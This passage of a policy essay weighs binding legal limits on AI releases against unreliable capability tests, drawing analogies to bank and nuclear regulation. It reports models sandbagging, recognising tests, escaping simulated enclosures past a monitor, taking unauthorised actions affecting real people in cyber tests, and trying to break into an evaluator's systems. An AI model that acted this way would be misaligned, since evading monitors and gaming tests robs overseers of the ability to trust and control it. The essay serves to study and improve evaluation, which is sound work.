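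A simplified example shows the delay. A bank has $100 million in loans and owes depositors $92 million, so its capital is $8 million, or 8% of assets. Its borrowers then run into trouble, and the value of the loans falls to $90 million. The bank is now insolvent, but it recognises only $1 million of the loss each quarter. After a year it reports capital of $4 million on assets of $96 million, or 4.2%, and still counts as adequately capitalised. It becomes undercapitalised in the fifth quarter, at 3.2%, and critically undercapitalised in the seventh, at 1.1%. Supervisors then have up to 90 days to close it, so it could stay open for two years after it became insolvent.

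A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just on the permitted side of it. IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, reported that it was well capitalised at the end of March 2008 and failed that July. The Treasury Department's inspector general found that IndyMac's regulator had let it count towards its March capital $18 million that its parent company provided in May. Without this backdating, IndyMac would have dropped into the next capital category and faced limits on its funding. Anthropic's threshold for automated research could create a similar temptation. If crossing it had stopped the company's work, both sides would have argued over the assumptions behind METR's estimate, which was very close to the threshold.

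Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, but capital rules did not require the bank to subtract most of those losses from its capital. Supervisors therefore had a precise figure, produced by trained accountants under detailed standards, that omitted the most important loss.

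For AI, the closest equivalent of bank capital would be a count of reported incidents. If a law restricted Larkspur only after three confirmed attacks on utilities, attackers would already have been using it for months. A capability test before release should give earlier warning, although it too can lag if it measures last year's dangers. Acting late is also harder to remedy with AI. When the government closes a failed bank, it can usually protect insured depositors and sell the business to a competitor over a weekend, but it has no comparable way to repair the damage from a dangerous open-weight model.

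### Which rules can cope with poor measurement

The most automatic of these rules depend much more than the others on reliable measurements. A reactor's pressure limit works because pressure has a stable physical connection to the danger. Capital ratios are less closely connected to a bank's survival, and tumours in rats fed enormous doses turned out to be a weak predictor of human cancer. A law that blocked the release of any AI model above a fixed hacking score would need evidence that the score predicts real attacks and will keep doing so as evaluators improve their methods.

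The FDA's power to stop a trial for lack of information needs much less precision. Suppose Larkspur's developer submits a week of automated tests with almost no elicitation. An official with a similar power could delay the release for lack of evidence, without proving that Larkspur is dangerous. The developer would then gain by testing properly rather than by not looking for dangers. Officials could abuse the power by repeatedly asking for one more study, so the FDA's duties to give reasons and to reply within 30 days matter.

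Requiring permission to restart also works without an exact threshold. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could not have quantified how much sleeping in the control room was too much, but it could keep the reactors shut down until the company persuaded it that the problem was over. This shifted the burden of proof to the people who knew the most about the plant.

Discretion also has a poor record, since officials with ample power to act waited at Davis-Besse and during the savings and loan crisis. A legislature could reduce that problem for AI without relying on a capability score, by making the response automatic for facts that are easy to verify, such as whether a developer has run the required tests or whether its filter is on. Officials would still have to decide the hardest question, such as whether seven successes in twenty is too many, but a company could no longer avoid that decision by submitting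 nothing.

Standard reporting is useful even where no limit exists. King and Lenox needed it to compare the members of Responsible Care with other companies. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a government report credits their research with helping to improve the programme. AI developers still choose most of what they publish about their models' behaviour, so nobody could run the same study on the companies that signed the White House accord.

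## Whether test results are reliable enough to carry legal force

A law that blocks releases based on test results will sometimes block a harmless model and sometimes allow a dangerous one. The main technical objection to binding limits is that both mistakes are too common and too hard to predict for a government to use test results to decide what a company may sell. Recent evidence shows that the tests do have serious errors and that some of these errors are getting worse, but not all of them are arguments against binding limits.

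### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers tried. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. When another team gave it better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). A law restricting any model that scored above 50% would have cleared the same model after the first test and restricted it after the second.

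Newer models may need less of this help because developers train them to use tools. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might happen but were very unsure. Good elicitation still takes time. METR chooses suitable helper software on a small practice set, runs the model six times on each of its main tasks and has people check suspicious runs. This takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Testers who got Larkspur four days before launch could not finish this process in time.

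How much effort testers need to make depends on the threat. To judge whether criminals could misuse Larkspur, testers only have to get more out of it than the criminals would. They can probably outdo amateurs, especially if the developer gives the testers a version without safety training. They may not outdo a foreign government's hackers, and if Larkspur is an open-weight model, attackers can work on it as freely as the testers can. To judge what a model might do on its own initiative, testers would need to find the limit of its abilities, and they can't know when they have reached it.

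### Models that recognise a test

Models now often suspect that someone is testing them. In a November study, OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of trials of one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of its coding tool, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The models could therefore distinguish the test from real use fairly well.

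A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate the size or direction of the effect. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt.

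During AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. An official deciding whether to release one of the newer models would need to know which explanation is correct.

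A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did it unprompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). OpenAI has since found examples in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports, though it isn't clear how common they are. The possibility of sandbagging makes even ordinary results harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried about sandbagging, but the drop may have been chance.

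Testers can look for such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable. AISI tracked how easily a monitor could catch a model doing something undesirable, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

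The institute also told models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosures, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

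Giving the monitor more information doesn't always help. In another AISI simulation, a monitoring model missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it was shown only the actions, and 51% when it was also shown the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why. These problems affect tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model that completes a capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercise has demonstrated the ability, whatever its reasoning.

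### Gaps in coverage

Testers can only find dangers they look for. Larkspur's testers simulated a water utility. If nobody simulated a railway signalling system, a clean report is no evidence about whether the model could attack one. An average score can also hide how much a model's performance varies between tasks. METR found that GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert a little over two hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a modest overall hacking score might therefore break into one kind of controller every time.

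A test's format can also cause it to miss some of a model's behavior. On 13 November Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For example, Larkspur might refuse a single request for information but provide the same information over twenty small questions.

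Having AI write more tests to fill these gaps doesn't work well yet. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops distinguishing between models once they can all pass it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted an expanded set too. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the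 hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks models can complete become about ten times longer each year, so a test that is hard in January may be too easy by the end of the year.

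The task lengths are themselves uncertain, because METR bases them mostly on how long a limited number of people took to do the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample extremely small and biased. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports part of this criticism. It found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

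METR's measure is therefore better for tracking how fast the field is moving than for placing one model exactly, which a release law would require. If a law restricted models with a horizon above 24 hours, a model measured at 27 hours would be restricted. But with an error of that size, its true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

### From a score to real harm

Test tasks are usually tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In OpenAI's own research, its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam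 uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do at work.

Models also sometimes cheat, which can raise their scores even if they lack the skill the test is meant to measure. UK AISI counts such attempts and treats its figures as lower bounds. It reports that in one case it had set up a hacking test incorrectly, so nobody could solve it, and the model went outside the test and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. That run would be weak evidence of whether the model could do the intended task, though the attempted break-in would worry a tester for other reasons.

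These errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. But a criminal attacking a hundred water utilities can spend months trying and needs only one success, whereas an engineer needs code that works nearly every time. A test score could therefore overstate Larkspur's usefulness to a software company and still understate its usefulness to that criminal.

### A hundred models

Such errors could lead a law to block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose an authority tests 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and its test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 4 dangerous models and about 9.5 safe ones, so only about 30% of its flags would be right (4 ÷ 13.5). False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are so many more safe models. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, fewer than 8% of the flags would be right. Nobody knows the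 real proportion of dangerous models.

The authority could give the flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates. This would again flag 3.2 of the dangerous models and 0.95 of the safe ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But the two tests together would miss 1.8 of the 5 dangerous models, 1 in the first test and 0.8 in the second.

Independent tests are hard to achieve because two teams that use the same simulated network will make some of the same mistakes. If the second test repeated 95% of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, only 44% of the flags raised by both tests would be right (3.8 ÷ 8.55).

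The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let the harm from wrongly delaying a safe model, including what the public loses by waiting, be 1, and let the harm from releasing a dangerous one be L. The authority could also lower the score at which it flags a model. Suppose this caught 95% of the dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed | Total cost | Cheapest when L is |
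|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | 5 | 0 | 5L | Below 0.3 |
| Restrict after two flags | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 + 1.8L | 0.3 to 10.7 |
| Restrict after one flag | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 + L | 10.7 to 25.3 |
| Restrict after one flag at the lower score | 0.25 | 28.5 | 28.5 + 0.25L | 25.3 to 266 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 95 | 95 | Above 266 |

Acting on one flag instead of two stops 0.8 more dangerous models and delays 8.55 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if L, the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a wrongful delay, is above about 10.7 (8.55 / 0.8). If a wrongful delay costs $50 million and releasing a dangerous model costs $1 billion on average, L is 20 and one flag should be enough. If the harm averages $20 billion, L is 400, and the cheapest rule is not to release any model on the basis of this test.

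That last result complicates the argument that unreliable tests are a reason not to have binding limits. Poor tests are a good reason not to restrict models when a mistake would do little harm, but they are a reason to wait for better evidence before releasing anything when a mistake could be catastrophic. Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad the worst outcomes are, which no evaluation of a single model can settle.

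### Presence, absence and the burden of proof

A success proves that Larkspur can break into the simulated utility, even if it later fails, unless the success came from cheating or a scoring error. The 30% figure is about whether a flagged model is dangerous outside the test, so it doesn't contradict this.

Failure is much weaker evidence. If Larkspur failed all twenty attempts, its true success rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail twenty times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The 14% figure accounts only for chance, not for better tools, a different utility or a model that held back.

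In the example, 86.5 models pass the first test and 1 of them is dangerous, so passing lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 1.2%. That assumes the test catches 80% of dangerous models. If all the dangerous models recognised the test and held back, it would catch none. The chance of danger among the models that passed would be 5.5%, slightly higher than before testing, because the test would have removed only safe models.

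The burden of proof decides what happens in these unclear cases, and the tests' weaknesses count against whichever side carries it. If the authority must show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, two flags (77%) are enough to stop a release but one (30%) isn't. If the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1%, even a model that passed (1.2%) has to wait.

Tests are better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent, so a sensible law might divide the burden of proof. The authority would have to show that Larkspur can break into a water utility. The developer, which knows the model best, would then have to show why releasing it would still be safe. Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a model will never do harm, so the law would have to ask for less, such as good evidence that the remaining risk is small.

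### Safety cases and declared assumptions

A safety case is the usual way to present that evidence. It starts with a specific claim, such as "releasing Larkspur will not meaningfully increase attacks on water utilities", and breaks that into smaller claims that evidence can support. Larkspur succeeded seven times in twenty, so the developer can't argue that it lacks the ability. The developer would have to rely on safeguards, and might claim that filters block requests about industrial controls, that staff close suspicious accounts quickly, and that nobody can easily steal the model. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest claim instead of arguing about whether Larkspur is "safe".

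A developer could reasonably claim that bypassing a model's safeguards takes hours of expert work, but not that it is impossible. By December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

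Safety cases also contain assumptions that are easy to miss. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that the law should require developers to list and defend them, with outside experts reviewing the defence. For a model that already exists, the developer would have to show that:

- it has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test task could not succeed at the real one;
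- the testers brought out the model's full relevant ability.

Developers usually also assume that future models will show milder warning signs before they gain a dangerous ability, and early enough for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify this assumption rigorously. An ability and its supposed warning sign might appear at the same time.

Under the proposal, development would stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions. Because developers would have to defend their tests, they could no longer offer weak ones as reassurance.

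Applied strictly to high-risk models, the proposal would come close to a ban until the science improved. Barnett and Thiergart consider some of the assumptions defensible for misuse by people, at least in principle, but they see no clear way to justify assuming that tests have drawn out a model's full ability to cause harm on its own. A near-ban would be more acceptable to someone who thinks L is in the hundreds than to someone who thinks it is 5. A milder law could still require the declaration but use it to decide how much weight a test result deserves.

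### Once a result has legal consequences

The error rates in the 100-model example would probably change if a law used them. When a bad result can cost a developer $50 million, the developer has a reason to change the result, in addition to the incentive not to test at all.

One way to game a test is to train the model to pass it. Larkspur's developer could train the model on simulated water utilities until it reliably refused to attack them, without changing what it could do to a power station. Developers of dangerous models would gain most from this. If it cut the share of dangerous models the test catches from 80% to 40%, the authority would flag 2 dangerous models and still flag 9.5 safe ones, so only about 17% of its flags would be right. Outsiders have trouble checking for this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and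 colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found no major developer that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with test questions. It would help if testers kept their tasks secret and replaced them often.

A developer might also choose a friendly evaluator, and could gain from having a choice even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose it hires three, each with an independent 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, and submits only the most favourable report. All three would catch the model about 51% of the time (0.8³), so the developer could submit a clean report on a dangerous model almost half the time. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to disclose every test they commission.

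Payment can also make results less reliable, because an evaluator that finds too many problems may lose its next contract. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI evaluators, although Larkspur's abilities are harder to measure than smoke.

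Developers can also influence an official tester they did not choose. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of the models it was testing. Exame reports that AISI considered its evaluations less effective and harder to compare as a result. OpenAI may have had good security reasons, but a law that relied on such results would still need to specify who decides which tools the testers use.

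### Judges and technical evidence

A developer that loses months of sales will probably go to court. American courts ask whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and explained how it led to the decision. Judges don't usually repeat the agency's scientific work, and they tend to defer to its technical predictions, but they overturn decisions with a gap in the reasoning. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown a significant risk at the old one. The agency then estimated the risk and imposed the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987.

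An authority that stopped Larkspur because of "seven successes in twenty" would face the same challenge. It would need to explain why seven was too many, how the simulation resembled a real utility, and what a criminal could already do without Larkspur. It could not take nine years to improve its answer. Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic would have been hard to defend against such a challenge.

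Court review also conflicts with secrecy. A developer needs to see the test tasks to answer the evidence against it, but it can then train its next model on them. The evidence may also be secret for commercial reasons. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had access to that evidence but were very uncertain how to interpret it.

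Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a compromise for scientific conferences that could also suit courts. Researchers would publish their evidence where this was safe, and otherwise show it to approved reviewers in confidence. If those reviewers could not see it either, researchers could mention the evidence but not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold. A court could apply the same principle to both sides. Judges and cleared experts would examine the tasks in private, the testers would retire any task the developer had seen, and the court would not base a ban or a release on evidence that no outsider had checked.

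### Acting before the science is settled

Supporters of binding limits reply that regulators in other fields act without waiting for certainty. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, although it could not prove how much of the harm came from exhaust fumes rather than paint, food and other sources. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976, saying that the agency could act on a serious risk without proof of harm. Americans' blood lead levels then fell sharply. In 2002 European judges similarly upheld a ban on giving farm animals the antibiotic virginiamycin, although scientists disagreed about whether its use would spread drug resistance to people. The court allowed precaution but said that a purely hypothetical risk would not have been enough.

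These cases show that uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a legal limit, and they set a standard that some AI findings could meet. A model that has broken into a realistic simulated utility poses more than a hypothetical risk, even if nobody can say how many real attacks would follow. An authority with that evidence could reasonably delay Larkspur's release for a few months while its developer improved the filters, as long as the authority gave reasons and reviewed the decision when new results came in.

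The reply is less convincing for a law under which a score automatically decides whether a model can be released. The Delaney Clause shows that such a rule can age badly, and margins for error and retests would only partly solve the problem. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas lead behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a child's blood. METR also had to replace much of its test within two years, while a lead measurement from 1976 still meant the same thing ten years later.

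The comparison also gives little support to official safety certificates, which AISI avoids partly because the science is too new. The agencies in these cases imposed restrictions because they had some evidence of danger, which is easier to get than evidence that a model is safe.

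## The parts of a tripwire

Holden Karnofsky gave a detailed early account of tripwires for AI in two papers he wrote in 2024, before he joined Anthropic. The first, published that September with the Carnegie Endowment, works through one example, a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people both know how to make such weapons and want to, and a model that could advise anyone as well as an expert would remove much of that protection.

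In his example, the tripwire is the ability to give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model had this ability could offer it only if it could reliably keep determined users from getting that help. It would also have to secure the model so that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep a copy.

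People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain the ability can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects it next year gets safeguards in time, and a sceptic expects to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to build on companies' promises in as little as about two years. He did not think the approach suited dangers that accumulate through many small incidents.

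That December, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities as candidates:

- advising a novice on making a basic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping moderately funded state programmes develop far more damaging ones;
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much more effective for the money;
- raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence agencies;
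- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

Karnofsky looked for threats that had a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and that required safeguards too difficult to build at short notice. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to the first cases before the losses grew too large. He called the list a sketch. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

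Two years later, models appear to have reached at least one of the six. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws for about 50 organisations. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found.

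AI research may be another, since METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Karnofsky had proposed comparing progress with the pace of 2022–2024, but METR used a mostly later period, so the two measures don't match exactly.

The evidence on weapons advice is less clear, because the developers that added safeguards in 2025 had not confirmed that their models had this ability and could only say that they had not ruled it out. Persuasion has received less attention, and neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a threshold for it.

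A company's promise can specify only an ability and a response, but a law needs more detail. It has to define the models it covers, what evaluators measure, the threshold, and a safety margin for growth and error. It must also specify who runs the test, with what access and by what deadline, and what the developer has to do after a bad result. It also needs a condition for lifting the limit, a way to appeal, and a way to revise the numbers.

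### Choosing the models

If the definition is too narrow, a developer can build a dangerous model just outside it, but if it is too broad, small companies pay for tests their models don't need. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, recalls a warning that a frontier company of 30 people might have to move its entire staff onto security to meet the strictest standards.

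Most AI laws base their thresholds on computing power, mainly because officials can know it in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but points out that people often discover what a model can do only after training or release. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

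Developers can get around a limit on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four methods: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model use far more compute when it answers. It therefore recommends using compute only as a first screen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That threshold rises as the best models improve, but a company couldn't be sure before training whether its model would meet it.

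Companies need to know the thresholds. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. A model review could work the same way, with public screening thresholds and secret tests.

### What to measure

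Computing power is a reasonable basis for deciding which models to test but a poor one for deciding which to stop, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they do. METR made a similar distinction in its March 2025 advice to the White House, which suggested that governments consider requiring reports and outside oversight above a scale threshold, and stronger security above a capability threshold.

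A capability test measures the danger more directly, but developers are finding it harder to use one to show that a model is safe. Painter explains that companies had mostly relied on "inability arguments", in which they claim a model is safe because it fails the relevant tasks. By early 2025, models did about as well on METR's eight-hour research tasks as human experts did in their first two hours. As models fail fewer tasks, Painter suggests, companies might have to base some triggers on how people use the models or on incident reports.

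Like bank capital ratios, incident reports reveal problems late, so they work best as a backup for dangers nobody thought to test for. Some companies lack this backup. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework 0% for monitoring external risks because all the framework's indicators concerned its models' abilities.

A failed safeguard is easier to observe than a dangerous ability, and usually easier to fix. But a weak filter matters only if the model can do something dangerous, so a rule based on safeguards alone would penalise harmless models. Karnofsky's example avoids this because the rule applies only to models with the dangerous ability, and the quality of their safeguards then determines whether they can be released.

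### Setting the threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models into those above and those below it. If the threshold is vague, people will still have to argue after the test about whether a model crossed it. Karnofsky found this problem in company policies that used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". An exact score avoids that argument but can become a poor measure of the danger, especially if developers train for the test.

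Karnofsky's answer was "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For the weapons example, an amateur would use the model to complete a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. For hacking, people as skilled as a moderately funded state's hackers would use it to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. If a model passed, officials should assume it might have the dangerous ability, because there would be no harder practical test to rule it out. Cheaper tests could then focus on skills a model would need to pass the limit eval.

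Another approach is to set several thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes three for cyberattacks: helping a person carry out a multi-step attack, finding new security flaws independently, and breaking into a well-defended target from start to finish without help. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have US agencies publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, modelled partly on laboratory biosafety levels. With several levels, a small error in a score is less likely to switch a model between no restriction and a total ban.

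### Calculating the safety margin

The trigger has to be lower than the level a regulator wants to prevent, because an ability can grow between tests. Suppose the regulator wants extra safeguards in place before a developer's models exceed 100 units on a scale of hacking ability, and the developer tests every 3 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for task length. If hacking ability grew at the same rate, it could increase 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.78-fold, between tests. The trigger would therefore need to be near 56 (100 ÷ 1.78).

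The table gives the trigger for other intervals and for a doubling time of 7 months, which was METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Time between tests | Trigger if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82 | 91 |
| 3 months | 56 | 74 |
| 6 months | 31 | 55 |

These figures are illustrative. The units are invented, and METR's rate comes mostly from software tasks, so hacking ability could grow faster or slower. Naam argues that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing much more slowly in real research than on such benchmarks. If the same is true of hacking, a trigger of 56 would stop some models too early.

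Equal multiples of task length also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular above 30 minutes, the range that matters for today's frontier models.

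The margin may also have to cover measurement error. In January, METR (2026) gave an upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 that was 2.3 times its best estimate. With an error that large, a model measured at 56 might already be at 129. Allowing for both growth and error would lower the trigger to about 24 (56 ÷ 2.3).

Safeguards also take time to build. If they took four months and the developer kept improving its models meanwhile, the margin would have to cover seven months of growth. The trigger would then be about 26, or about 11 with measurement error included. Blocking releases at 11 would hold back many harmless models, so a regulator could use the lower figures for less demanding responses. The developer would start building safeguards at 11, test every month at 24, and have to hold the model back at 56.

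### Automatic and discretionary triggers

With an automatic trigger, Larkspur's developer knows before training that a score of 56 means a hold, so it can budget for safeguards, and officials can't give way under pressure. But the rule applies even when everyone can see that the score is misleading. A discretionary trigger lets officials consider other evidence, such as whether older models can do the same thing. But they may also do nothing, or act for reasons they don't disclose.

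The June order against Anthropic had the second problem. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and that it privately negotiated the terms for lifting the controls. De Mooy argues that a proper process needs published thresholds and fixed timelines, and that purely discretionary decisions depend on relationships and often on politics.

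The type of trigger also affects when companies lobby. If the rule is automatic, they argue about the threshold before anyone has tested a particular model, often in public and against rivals with different interests. A discretionary rule lets a single company argue privately about one model when it already knows how much it stands to lose.

A law can combine an automatic stop with official discretion. A finding above the threshold could stop a release without anyone's approval, and officials would then have a month to confirm or lift the hold, with written reasons. The hold would stay in place unless they lifted it, so they could not let a model through by avoiding the decision. A false alarm would usually delay the release by about a month. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends more discretion than this. Under its approach, crossing a threshold prompts closer scrutiny, and the release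 decision depends on a broader review of the company's safeguards and risks.

### Choosing the evaluator

An evaluator may be too friendly to the developer that chose it and, without inside access, may not learn enough to dispute the developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the model's internals, training process, computing use, governance records and staff, in proportion to what the audit is meant to establish. They would also require financial disclosure by auditors, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers.

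They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit relied on the company's word. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and say the leading developers should soon reach the next. That second level involves more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

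METR's work at Anthropic shows what better access can add. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the survey it relied on had weaknesses. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data for its later study and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

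METR says companies have given it free use of their models. By August, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably doesn't need this help financially. But however much money METR has, a company can still refuse it access unless a law requires otherwise.

More access also creates security risks. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, at the company's offices. That limits what thieves could take from the auditor, but it may give the company some influence over who sees the evidence.

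### Setting a deadline

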